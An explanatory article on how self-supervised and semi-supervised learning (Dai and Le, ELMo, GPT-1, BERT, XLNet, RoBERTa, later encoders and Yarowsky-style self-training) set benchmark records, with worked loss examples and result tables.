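# Learning from unlabelled data: how self-supervised and semi-supervised methods set records in language, vision, summarisation and translation

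## What can a machine learn from data that nobody has labelled?

Self-supervised and semi-supervised learning are two families of methods for training machine-learning models on unlabelled data. A label is the answer a model should learn to give, such as the category of a photograph or the translation of a sentence. People produce most labels by hand, which makes them slow and expensive to collect, while raw text and photographs are plentiful. Between about 2018 and 2020, systems that had learned mostly from unlabelled data took the top scores on standard tests, first in language understanding and then in image recognition, summarisation and translation. Many of those systems were also larger than their predecessors or trained for longer, so it is unclear from the scores alone how much the unlabelled data contributed.

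### One task, three kinds of training

Sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable is a standard exercise, and small enough to follow by hand. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, taken from the film site IMDb, contains 25,000 labelled reviews for training, another 25,000 for testing, and more without labels.

In supervised learning, the model learns only from the labelled reviews. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, describes a very simple classifier that turns each review into a few numbers, such as how many words come from a list of positive words and how many from a list of negative ones. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into the probability that the review is favourable. For a sample review that complains that "the writing is second-rate" but praises the cast and the music, the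 probability is 0.70.

Training needs a measure of how wrong that is. The usual one is cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

loss = −ln p(correct answer)

If the label is "favourable", the loss is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. If the label is "unfavourable", which the model gave a probability of only 0.30, the loss is −ln 0.30, or 1.2. The loss is zero when the model gives the right answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

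Training then adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Jurafsky and Martin work through one such step for a simplified classifier whose weights all start at zero, so it gives every review a probability of 0.5. The training example is a favourable review with three positive words and two negative ones. After one step, the weight on positive words is 0.15, the weight on negative words is 0.10, and the probability for this review has risen to about 0.67. The weight on negative words rose too because those words happened to occur in a favourable review. Only other labelled reviews can correct that, which is why supervised learning needs thousands of labels.

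Semi-supervised learning keeps the loss on labelled reviews and adds a second loss computed from unlabelled ones. One method replaces a few words of an unlabelled review with synonyms. The rating should not change, so if the model gives the original 0.70 and the altered copy 0.45, training reduces the gap. Another method treats the model's confident predictions as labels, so an unlabelled review that scores 0.97 joins the training set as a favourable one. Nobody has checked that label, and if it is wrong, the model trains on its own mistake. Both methods still need the labelled reviews to define what "favourable" means.

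Self-supervised learning ignores the verdicts and takes its answers from the text. A word is hidden, and the model has to predict it. The writer of the sample review felt an urge to get off the couch, so a model that has read as far as "get off the" must predict "couch". As Jurafsky and Martin point out, this is classification again, with every word of the vocabulary as a class, so the same loss applies. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 words has a loss of 10.8 on this example, and a model that gives "couch" a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.4. Because this training doesn't involve judging films, developers still have to fine-tune the resulting pre-trained model to sort reviews, which means training it further on labelled ones. They hope that it then needs fewer labelled reviews, or does better with the same number.

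Most of the record-setting systems of 2018 to 2020 rest on one of three recipes, or on a mixture:

- Predict a hidden part: the developers remove some of the input and train the model to restore it from the rest.
- Agree across altered copies: the model should respond in the same way to an example and to a cropped, reworded or otherwise changed version of it.
- Learn from one's own guesses: a model labels the unlabelled data, and a new model (or the same one) trains on those labels.

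### An early case, and a muddle over names

Researchers have not used the terms "self-supervised" and "semi-supervised" consistently. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) pre-trained networks on raw text and then fine-tuned them on labelled reviews, which most people would now call self-supervised pre-training. *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models* (2017) uses "semi-supervised" in the same way. The term makes some sense, since the whole procedure uses both labelled and unlabelled data. Some systems also belong to both families. The classifier in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) starts from Dai and Le's kind of pre-training and adds a semi-supervised method. The error that training reduces on the unlabelled examples is a safer guide to a method's family than the paper's title.

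Dai and Le, both at Google, used LSTMs, which are networks that read a text word by word and keep a running memory of it. They tried two pre-training tasks. One was next-word prediction, which makes the network a language model. The other was a sequence autoencoder, in which the network compresses a whole review into a list of numbers and must reproduce the review from that list. They tested the pre-trained networks on the IMDb reviews and on Rotten Tomatoes, a smaller set of 10,662 items that are mostly single sentences.

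| Preparation of the network | IMDb test error | Rotten Tomatoes test error |
|---|---|---|
| None (random starting weights) | 13.50% | 20.3% |
| Language model | 7.64% | 21.7% |
| Autoencoder | 7.24% | 20.3% |
| Autoencoder, with IMDb reviews added | – | 18.6% |
| Autoencoder, with 7.9 million Amazon film reviews added | – | 16.7% |

(For the language model on IMDb, Dai and Le's text has 8.98% where their table has 7.64%. The autoencoder comes out ahead either way.)

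Unlabelled text seems to have helped a great deal in the IMDb column. The training set had 25,000 labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, averaging 241 words each. Together they contain about 18 million words for a model to predict. Most of those words carry little information about whether the reviewer liked the film, but there are about 700 times as many words as labels.

Part of the six-point drop in error came from more stable training, though. Dai and Le found that without pre-training, the LSTM was unstable on long documents, and training broke down if they enlarged the network or let it learn across longer stretches of text. When they started from the autoencoder's weights, such changes hardly mattered. An architecture without this instability might therefore have gained less from pre-training.

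Rotten Tomatoes is the cleaner experiment because its texts are short and the instability was milder. Pre-training on the dataset's own sentences gained nothing there. The error fell only when Dai and Le added outside text, and it fell further when they added more. They also compared their result with earlier systems trained on 215,154 additional labels for phrases within the sentences, the best of which reached an error rate of 14.6%. The 7.9 million free reviews therefore helped somewhat less than the paid-for labels. This comparison is an early attempt at an exchange rate between unlabelled text and labels, but the networks differed, so the two figures can't establish one.

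### The tests and what their scores mean

The main benchmark for language understanding was *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which gathered nine existing English tasks. One is a film-review task with 67,000 labelled training examples. In the largest, with 393,000, a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the smallest, WNLI, it must work out what a pronoun refers to, with 634 training examples and 146 test examples. Developers upload their system's answers to a website, which scores each task and averages the nine scores with equal weight. Wang and colleagues deliberately included small tasks, expecting them to make models trained from scratch on each task uncompetitive. GLUE therefore favoured pre-training by design, which makes the success of pre-trained models on it a little less surprising.

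*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tests reading with 107,785 questions that paid crowdworkers wrote about 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of the passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Exact match is the share of answers that match a human answer exactly, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If a system answers "under gravity", one of its two words is right (precision 0.5) and it has found the only word required (recall 1), so its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.67. A later version, SQuAD 2.0, adds 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer, according to the *Question Answering Survey* (2021).

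Whether a system "beat humans" on SQuAD can depend on which human score is used. Rajpurkar and colleagues put human F1 at 86.8%, while *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) lists a human F1 of 91.2% and an exact match of 82.3% for version 1.1.

ImageNet is the corresponding test for vision. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe a yearly contest on photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories, with one label per picture. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model's best guess matches the label. The contest ranked entries by top-5 error, the share for which the label is not among the model's five best guesses. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) lists 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images with hidden labels.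 Most of its experiments use the validation images as the test set, and later papers do the same, so one point of top-1 accuracy usually corresponds to 500 photographs.

Supervised learning had already done very well here. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), compared with about 5% for a trained person. The organisers then retired the classification contest. Researchers who wanted to show the value of unlabelled images had to beat these supervised results.

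CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as aeroplane, frog and truck. Researchers report the error on 10,000 test pictures. In semi-supervised experiments, they typically keep the labels of a few thousand or a few dozen training pictures and discard the other labels. The unlabelled data is therefore unusually tidy, because every picture belongs to one of the ten categories.

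Summaries and translations have no single right answer, so the usual scores count the words that a system's output shares with a human-written reference. Lin gives an example in *ROUGE*, the standard package for scoring summaries, with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" contains three of the reference's four words, for a ROUGE-1 score of 0.75, and one of its three word pairs ("the gunman"), for a ROUGE-2 score of 0.33. The candidate "the gunman kill police" gets the same two scores, although it reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of shared words in the same order and allows gaps, gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5.

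ROUGE began as a measure of recall, or how much of the reference appears in the output, though later papers mostly report an F1 version. BLEU, the usual score for translation, starts from precision, or how much of the output appears in the reference. It combines the results for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, normally on a scale of 0 to 100. The two-word output "the gunman" would be perfect on precision alone, so BLEU also multiplies the score by a penalty for short output, which is e^(1 − 4/2), or 0.37, for a four-word reference. Neither measure gives credit for a good paraphrase in different words.

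A "record" on these tests is the best score reported so far on the same test examples, and it may be only slightly better than the previous one. In August 2019 Facebook AI (2019) announced that RoBERTa, its retrained version of Google's language model BERT, had taken first place on GLUE with an average of 88.5, ahead of XLNet's 88.4. WNLI has only 146 test examples but counts for a ninth of that average, so getting one or two more pronouns right there is enough to raise it by 0.1. Dai and Le's error rate of 7.24% on IMDb beat an earlier 7.42%, a difference of 45 reviews out of 25,000. Large jumps, such as the ones on GLUE that followed BERT, are better evidence that a method works than the order at the top of the table.

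### The pattern as observers saw it in 2019

When Facebook AI announced RoBERTa on 14 August 2019, it credited semi-supervised learning for its first places in that year's WMT translation contest and self-supervised learning for its GLUE result. It also raised the possibility of systems with "less reliance on the large amounts of labeled training data". The company was describing its own products, but the results were public, and several systems had passed GLUE's human baseline within a year of the benchmark's release.

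In *10 ML & NLP Research Highlights of 2019*, a review of the year, the language researcher Sebastian Ruder put "universal unsupervised pretraining" first ("unsupervised" means without labels). Ruder saw it spreading from language to computer vision, speech and biology, fields "where supervision had previously reigned supreme". In biology, researchers had pre-trained language models on protein sequences. Ruder considered this kind of pretraining important because models could now learn from far fewer labelled examples.

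Unlabelled data may raise the best score anyone can reach, or it may let a system reach a given score with fewer labels, and either can be true without the other. Much of Ruder's evidence from vision and speech concerned the second claim. RoBERTa's record cannot establish either, because Facebook AI changed several things at once. It trained the model for much longer than BERT, in larger batches, on about ten times as much text, and without one of BERT's two training tasks. A fair test would hold the model, the labels and the length of training fixed and vary only the unlabelled data, roughly as Dai and Le did with their Amazon reviews.

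## How did BERT and XLNet set language records from plain text?

BERT and XLNet are neural networks that learn by predicting hidden words in books, encyclopedia articles and web pages. Google released BERT in late 2018, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google published XLNet in June 2019. After fine-tuning on labelled examples for each task, both models led the GLUE and SQuAD benchmark rankings for a while. Earlier systems had also learned from plain text, and several of the techniques behind BERT and XLNet were already in use.

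### Word vectors, ELMo and GPT-1

One way to use raw text that took little computing power was to learn a vector, a list of numbers, for every word. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) learned good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. In their best-known method, a word's vector is trained to predict the words around it, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Developers then fed the vectors into their own supervised models.

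Context-free models assign each word one vector, whatever the sentence. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) gives the example of "bank", which has the same vector in "bank account" and "bank of the river".

ELMo, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained two LSTM language models on about 30 million sentences. One predicts the next word, and the other reads backwards and predicts the previous word. ELMo's vector is a weighted sum:

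ELMo = γ · (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

Here h₀ depends only on the word's spelling, while h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two LSTM layers, each with its forward and backward halves concatenated. Training on the task's labels sets the weights s, which add up to 1, and the scale γ, while the language models stay frozen.

Peters and colleagues added these vectors to existing systems for six tasks and set a record on each. On SQuAD, F1 rose from 81.1 to 85.8. Such systems typically used ordinary word vectors already, so the gain was in addition to any earlier benefit from unlabelled text. ELMo also reduced the amount of labelled data needed. In identifying who did what to whom, a system with ELMo and 1% of the training set did about as well as one without ELMo and 10% of it.

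OpenAI followed in June 2018 with GPT-1, a Transformer. Each layer of a Transformer recomputes each token's vector as a mixture of other tokens' vectors. The network calculates the proportions, known as attention, from the vectors themselves, so a pronoun can draw heavily on a name fifty words earlier. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained GPT-1 to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned the entire network on each task, whereas ELMo's developers had kept their pre-trained network frozen. GPT-1 raised the best GLUE score from 68.9 to 72.8.

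They also trained the same Transformer on the tasks' labels alone. Without pre-training, its average over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. The network and labels are the same in both runs, so the difference is a fairly direct measure of how much the unlabelled text helped. Two tasks with fewer than 10,000 labels account for about two thirds of it: rating how similar two sentences are (30.9 without pre-training, 82.0 with it) and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (18.9 and 45.4). But on RTE, an entailment task with only 2,500 labels, pre-training raised the score only from 53.8 to 56.0. A smaller network might also have done better from a random start, in which case 14.8 points overstates the benefit of the text. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM, while keeping the pre-training, lowered the average by 5.6 points.

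### How BERT learns from a page of text

GPT-1 reads from left to right, so in "I accessed the bank account", its vector for "bank" can depend on "I accessed the" but not on "account". ELMo uses the words on both sides, but its two language models work separately. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) wanted every layer to use both sides at once, but ordinary word prediction doesn't allow this. If tokens can attend to their right-hand neighbours, information about the word to be predicted passes into its neighbours' vectors in one layer and comes back in the next, so the network can copy the word instead of predicting it from context.

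BERT removes some words from the input and is trained to predict them. Wilson Taylor proposed filling in missing words in 1953, under the name "cloze procedure", as a way to measure how readable a text is.

BERT's training text consists of 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, without the lists and tables. A program cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 and picks 15% of the positions at random. In a passage of 200 tokens, that makes 30 positions. On average:

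- 24 of them (80%) get a special mask symbol in place of the token.
- 3 of them (10%) get a random token, so that "my dog is hairy" might become "my dog is apple".
- 3 of them (10%) keep the original token.

The network has to predict the original token at all 30 positions. The other 170 do not count towards the loss, which is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over the chosen positions:

loss = −(1/|M|) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x̂), summed over all positions i in M

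M is the set of chosen positions, xᵢ is the original token at position i, and x̂ is the altered passage. After training, the smaller of Google's two BERT models had a loss of about 1.4 on text held back from training, which corresponds to a probability of about one in four for the right token.

BERT uses this mixture instead of masking all 30 positions because the mask symbol never occurs in a film review or an exam question. With masks alone, fine-tuning would present the network with a different kind of input from the one it trained on. With the mixture, any ordinary-looking token might be one that the network has to predict, so it needs an informative vector for every position. In practice the mixture mattered little. On MNLI, GLUE's largest entailment task, accuracy was 84.2% with the mixture and 84.3% with masks alone. The difference was clearer only when BERT's weights stayed frozen.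 F1 for finding names in news reports was then 94.9 with the mixture and 94.0 with masks alone.

BERT also trained on next-sentence prediction, which meant judging whether one stretch of text followed another in the source. In half of the training pairs it did, and in the other half the second stretch came from somewhere else. For example, "the man went to the store" might be paired with its true continuation, a sentence about buying a gallon of milk, or with an unrelated sentence about penguins. Devlin and colleagues hoped this would prepare BERT for tasks about pairs of sentences, such as entailment. The exercise was easy, since the final model got 97% to 98% of the pairs right.

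BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (adjustable weights), about as many as GPT-1. BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Each model trained for a million steps, with 256 sequences of tokens per step, which amounts to about 40 passes over the text. Each model took four days to train, and BERT-large used 64 of Google's TPU chips.

### One new layer for each task

Fine-tuning adds very little to the network. Every input begins with a special marker, for which BERT computes a vector C just as it does for any token. To classify a text, developers multiply C by a small table of new weights W, with one row per class, and convert the results into probabilities:

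p = softmax(CWᵀ)

For an entailment task with three possible answers, BERT-large needs 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 new weights in addition to its 340 million pre-trained ones. Training on labelled examples then adjusts all the weights together. The GLUE experiments made three passes over the data.

On SQuAD, the answer is a stretch of the passage, so the new layer consists of two vectors, S for the start and E for the end. If Tᵢ is BERT's vector for token i, a stretch from token i to token j gets the score S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the system returns the stretch with the highest score. For the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, the opening marker serves as the "no answer" option. Anyone with the pre-trained model could reproduce each of these results in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU.

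BERT-large scored 80.5 on GLUE, against GPT-1's 72.8. That average includes WNLI, the small pronoun task, for which Devlin and colleagues submitted the most common answer every time because no trained system had yet beaten that strategy. They give these results for the other eight tasks:

| Task | Training labels | GPT-1 | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 392,000 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
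| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 363,000 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 108,000 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| SST-2 (is a film review favourable?) | 67,000 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,500 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 5,700 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 3,500 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
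| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,500 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |

BERT-large's lead over GPT-1 averages 3.8 points on the four tasks with the most labels and 10.7 points on the four with the fewest. Part of that difference reflects how much room was left to improve, since a system can gain at most 8.7 points on a task where GPT-1 already scores 91.3. The scores for CoLA and STS-B are also correlations rather than percentages of correct answers. Even so, the results on small tasks are striking, because a large network with only a few thousand labels would normally be expected to memorise them. Devlin and colleagues found that accuracy on MRPC kept rising with size, from 79.8% for a three-layer BERT to 87.8% for a 24-layer one.

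On SQuAD 1.1, BERT reached an F1 of 93.2, above the higher of the two published human scores, 91.2. That score came from combining seven networks that had also trained on TriviaQA, another set of labelled questions. A single network with the same extra training scored 91.8. On SQuAD 2.0, BERT's 83.1 was five points above the previous best but below the human score of 89.5.

The table's columns average 74.4 for GPT-1, 79.1 for BERT-base and 81.6 for BERT-large, so roughly a third of the improvement came with the bigger network. The rest came with several changes made together, because BERT-base also had four times as much text as GPT-1 and four times as many words in each training step. To isolate the effect of reading in both directions, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT-base on BERT's own text and compared it with a masked version, both without next-sentence prediction.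 The left-to-right version scored 77.8 F1 on SQuAD, against 87.9 for the masked one, and 77.5% accuracy on MRPC, against 86.5%. The gap on MNLI was much smaller, at 82.1% against 83.9%. GPT-1 had also scored 82.1% on MNLI with a quarter of the text, although on different test examples, so the additional text doesn't seem to have helped much on that task at least.

### XLNet and the order of prediction

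Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, raised two objections to BERT's training. The first was that mask symbols appear in the training text but never in real text, a mismatch that the 80/10/10 mixture only partly repairs. Judging by the experiment that used only masks, this was a minor problem for fine-tuned models.

Their other objection is that BERT predicts each masked word independently of the rest. Take the sentence "New York is a city" and hide the first two words. BERT's training maximises

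ln p(New | is a city) + ln p(York | is a city)

Suppose, to make up some numbers, that half of all sentences ending in "is a city" begin with "New York" and the other half with "Los Angeles". The best BERT can do is to give "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first gap, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. Multiplied together, these give "New York" a probability of 0.25, and "New Angeles" gets 0.25 as well. XLNet fills the gaps one after the other, so its training maximises

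ln p(New | is a city) + ln p(York | New, is a city)

Once "New" is in place, "York" can have a probability of 1, and the pair gets the correct 0.5.

Ordinary next-word prediction also works this way, but only from left to right. XLNet's training generalises it to every possible order:

maximise E_z [ Σ ln p(x_{z_t} | x_{z_1}, …, x_{z_{t−1}}) ], summed over t = 1, …, T

T is the number of tokens, z is a random ordering of the positions from 1 to T, and E_z is the average over all such orderings (a five-word sentence has 120). If the order is always 1, 2, 3 and so on, the formula reduces to GPT-1's objective. With random orders, each word's context is sometimes the words to its left, sometimes those to its right and often some of both. The words stay in place in the sentence, and the order changes only which tokens each token may attend to.

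The first few words in any order have almost no context, and training on them slowed learning. Yang and colleagues therefore had XLNet predict only about the last sixth of the words in each order, close to the 15% that BERT predicts.

Random orders create a problem that BERT doesn't have. Say the network has processed "is a city" and must next predict either the first word ("New") or the second ("York"). A standard Transformer would compute the same vector from "is a city" in both cases, and so the same probabilities. In BERT, the mask symbol marks the position of the missing word. XLNet has no mask symbol, so the vector that makes the prediction must contain the position of the missing word but not the word itself. To predict the next word in the order, however, the network must also use the word itself.

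No single vector can meet both requirements, so XLNet computes two for each position. It predicts the word from a "query" vector, which combines the position with the words that came earlier in the order. A "content" vector also includes the word at that position, for use in later predictions. The two streams of attention share their weights, and developers discard the query stream before fine-tuning, which leaves a normal Transformer.

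It is hard to judge from the example alone how much this matters. BERT picks its positions at random, so when it has to predict "York", the neighbouring "New" is usually visible, and BERT can learn the connection. Yang and colleagues accept that BERT learns some of these dependencies, but argue that XLNet always learns more of them from the same targets.

### Separating the objective, the training and the text

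XLNet's record-setting version trained on far more text than BERT, so Yang and colleagues also trained a version on the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT, with nearly the same settings. On all eleven tasks, this version scored higher than the best of three BERT variants for that task. The margin was usually between 0.4 and 2.3 points, such as 88.4 against BERT's 87.3 on MNLI and an F1 of 87.8 against 85.5 on SQuAD 2.0. The gap was larger on RTE, at 81.2 against 74.0, but Devlin and colleagues had found that fine-tuning could be unstable on such small datasets.

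Even this comparison changes both the architecture and the training objective, because XLNet builds on Transformer-XL, which stores vectors from the preceding stretch of text and so copes better with long passages. A further experiment with 12-layer networks separates their effects. Its results are more informative alongside those from *RoBERTa*, in which Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) retrained BERT-base on the same text. They kept the masks but dropped next-sentence prediction and used longer inputs throughout. RACE, in the last column, consists of multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils.

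| 12-layer network, trained on books and Wikipedia | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT-base | 76.3 | 84.3 | 64.3 |
| BERT-base as retrained by Liu and colleagues | 79.7 | 84.7 | 65.6 |
| Transformer-XL with BERT's masked prediction | 79.6 | 84.9 | 65.0 |
| XLNet-base | 81.3 | 85.8 | 66.1 |

XLNet-base beats the original BERT-base by five points on SQuAD 2.0, but most of that lead disappears with better training for BERT. The permutation objective seems to add one or two points on this benchmark.

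BERT turned out not to need next-sentence prediction. Devlin and colleagues had reported that removing it lowered accuracy on QNLI from 88.4% to 84.9%, but Liu and colleagues found that scores stayed level or rose slightly without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment may have removed the prediction task but still trained the network on pairs of unrelated passages.

Liu and colleagues then scaled up. RoBERTa has BERT-large's architecture and its masked objective, and they changed the amount of text and the length of training in separate steps. Their figures for XLNet come from its first version:

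| Model | Text | Sequences per step | Steps | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 13GB | 256 | 1,000,000 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| XLNet-large, BERT's text | 13GB | 256 | 1,000,000 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 94.4 |
| XLNet-large, more text | 126GB | 2,000 | 500,000 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, BERT's text | 16GB | 8,000 | 100,000 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160GB | 8,000 | 100,000 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
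| RoBERTa, longer training | 160GB | 8,000 | 300,000 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa, longest training | 160GB | 8,000 | 500,000 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

(The 13GB and the 16GB are the same books and Wikipedia, probably with slightly different cleaning.)

Training on ten times as much text for the same number of steps added 0.4 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.3 on each of the other two tasks. Training five times longer on the larger collection added 1.7, 0.9 and 0.8 points on the three tasks, in the same order. The biggest gain, 5.5, 2.4 and 1.6 points, came between BERT-large and the first RoBERTa, before any text was added. That gain reflects much more computation as well as better settings. The first RoBERTa trained on about 800 million full-length sequences, while BERT trained on 256 million and spent 90% of its steps on short ones.

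By a rough count, 100,000 of these steps amount to a hundred passes over the small collection or ten over the large one, so the experiment compares repeating text with adding new text, and repeating it worked almost as well. The extra 144GB may still have mattered more in longer training. A run of 500,000 steps on the small collection would have meant some 500 passes, but Liu and colleagues didn't report one, so we can't tell from the table how far the gains from longer training depended on having enough text.

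They also point out that their experiment increased the size and diversity of the text together, so it can't separate the two effects. The additions were 76GB of news, 38GB of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 31GB of story-like pages selected by a filter for text resembling Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that make up WNLI. A much smaller but equally varied addition might have brought the same 0.3 points.

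On these development examples, the longest-trained RoBERTa beats XLNet on all three tasks, even though it was trained with the objective that XLNet was meant to improve on. RoBERTa's lead of 0.1 in the GLUE ranking is weaker evidence, because both entries combined several networks and used tricks for individual tasks.

Yang and colleagues responded by retraining XLNet with RoBERTa's settings on a similar amount of text. XLNet then scored higher on most tasks, with 90.8 against 90.2 on MNLI and an F1 of 90.6 against 89.4 on SQuAD 2.0, though it was slightly behind on RTE and MRPC. Its lead was largest on the long passages of RACE (85.4 against 83.2), and Yang and colleagues think Transformer-XL may be the reason. On the IMDb reviews, XLNet's error rate was 3.20%, against 4.51% for BERT and 7.24% for Dai and Le's model with the same labels. The permutation objective looks like a real improvement,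 but a small one for the complexity it adds. It was no longer mainstream by 2026, when Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, in *ModernELECTRA*, named two dominant ways of pre-training encoders and did not include XLNet's.

### Next-word predictors take over

In an encoder network such as BERT, each token attends to the tokens on both sides of it. Encoders are good at filling gaps in an existing text. In a decoder such as GPT-1, each token attends only to earlier tokens. Decoders can generate text by predicting a token, appending it and predicting the next one.

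Radford and colleagues had already tried using this ability instead of fine-tuning. To classify a film review with GPT-1, they appended the word "very" and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable next word. Such tricks worked better and better as pre-training went on. OpenAI then released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 is a decoder with 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as BERT-large.

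GPT-3 was more convenient to use than encoders, but it did not beat them on their own tests. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor that GLUE's creators released in 2019, it scored 71.8 with a few dozen examples of each task in its prompt, while the best fine-tuned systems were close to 90. But users could describe a new task in words instead of collecting thousands of labels and fine-tuning a separate network for each task. The general-purpose chatbots and agents of 2026 descend from this line of models.

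Models were also reaching human scores on the benchmarks. RoBERTa's 88.5 on GLUE was already above the human baseline of 87.1. In 2019, Google's T5 came within a point of the human score of 89.8 on SuperGLUE, and Microsoft's DeBERTa, an encoder descended from BERT, passed that score in January 2021.

Next-word prediction took over for reasons other than how well it prepares a network to classify text. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters to compare the two objectives at equal size and on equal data. During fine-tuning, all of the models could use the context on both sides of each word. Masked prediction generally did better, most clearly on question answering, but next-word prediction was ahead early in training and its models were less sensitive to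 fine-tuning settings. The most reliable recipe used next-word prediction for the first quarter of the training steps and masked prediction for the rest.

Developers have since adopted such mixtures. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish encoder trained first on next-word prediction and then on filling in masked words. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) inserts a period of next-word prediction into the further training of French and English encoders. Other developers convert trained decoders into encoders, as *NeoMME* (2026) describes. It also cites Ettin, a matched set of encoders and decoders in which the encoders were better at classification and retrieval and the decoders were better at generating text.

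### Where encoders survive

Encoders still do much of the routine work in language processing. Shtopko and colleagues list classifying text, finding names in it, re-ranking search results, and computing the vectors that a chatbot's search component uses to find relevant documents. A search system may have to run its encoder on every document and every query, so a small, fast encoder is more useful than one that scores a point higher on GLUE.

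The best-known recent design is ModernBERT, which Warner, Chaffin and colleagues trained on 2 trillion tokens (*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, 2024). It accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT. According to *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026), the smaller version took 1,879 hours of computation on H100 chips to train, and the larger took 4,076. A multilingual relative, mmBERT, covers more than 1,800 languages.

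Making encoders bigger no longer helps much. Shtopko and colleagues report that in the Ettin models, each doubling in size between 17 million and 68 million parameters added about four points on GLUE, while going from 400 million to 1 billion added 0.8. They therefore study small encoders, building on replaced-token detection, the main alternative to BERT's objective. A small helper network fills the masked positions with plausible words, and the main network classifies each token as original or replaced, so the loss covers all tokens instead of 15% of them. Shtopko and colleagues still use BERT's 80/10/10 rule to prepare the helper's input.

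Used on its own, this method produces encoders that do very well on GLUE but poorly at search. DeBERTaV3-base, which was trained this way, averages 88.1 on GLUE, against 84.7 for BERT-base (by a different calculation from the official one). In a retrieval test with identical fine-tuning, however, DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 and BERT-base 38.9. Shtopko and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which only requires the network to decide whether each token is original, so the last layer doesn't have to preserve which word it was. They added a small task in which the network also reconstructs each token from the vectors of two tokens on either side of it. One of the resulting encoders scores 86.0 on GLUE with 31 million parameters, fewer than a third of BERT-base's. It trained on about a trillion tokens, whereas BERT made 40 passes over 3.3 billion words.

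## How can a classifier learn from its own guesses?

BERT and XLNet learn from plain text before anyone chooses a task, whereas semi-supervised methods start with a task. The oldest of these methods, self-training, trains a classifier on its own guesses about unlabelled examples.

### Seed words and self-made errors

The best-known early example in language processing is David Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995). Yarowsky wanted a program to distinguish the senses of words such as "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory. The only labels it started with came from one seed word per sense. It labelled "plant" as a living thing in sentences containing "life" and as a factory in those containing "manufacturing", which covered about 2% of 7,538 uses. The program then looked for other words that were common in one group and rare in the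 other, such as "animal" and "equipment", used them to label more sentences, and repeated this until few sentences were left unlabelled. It was over 96% accurate, about the same as a system trained on hand-labelled sentences.

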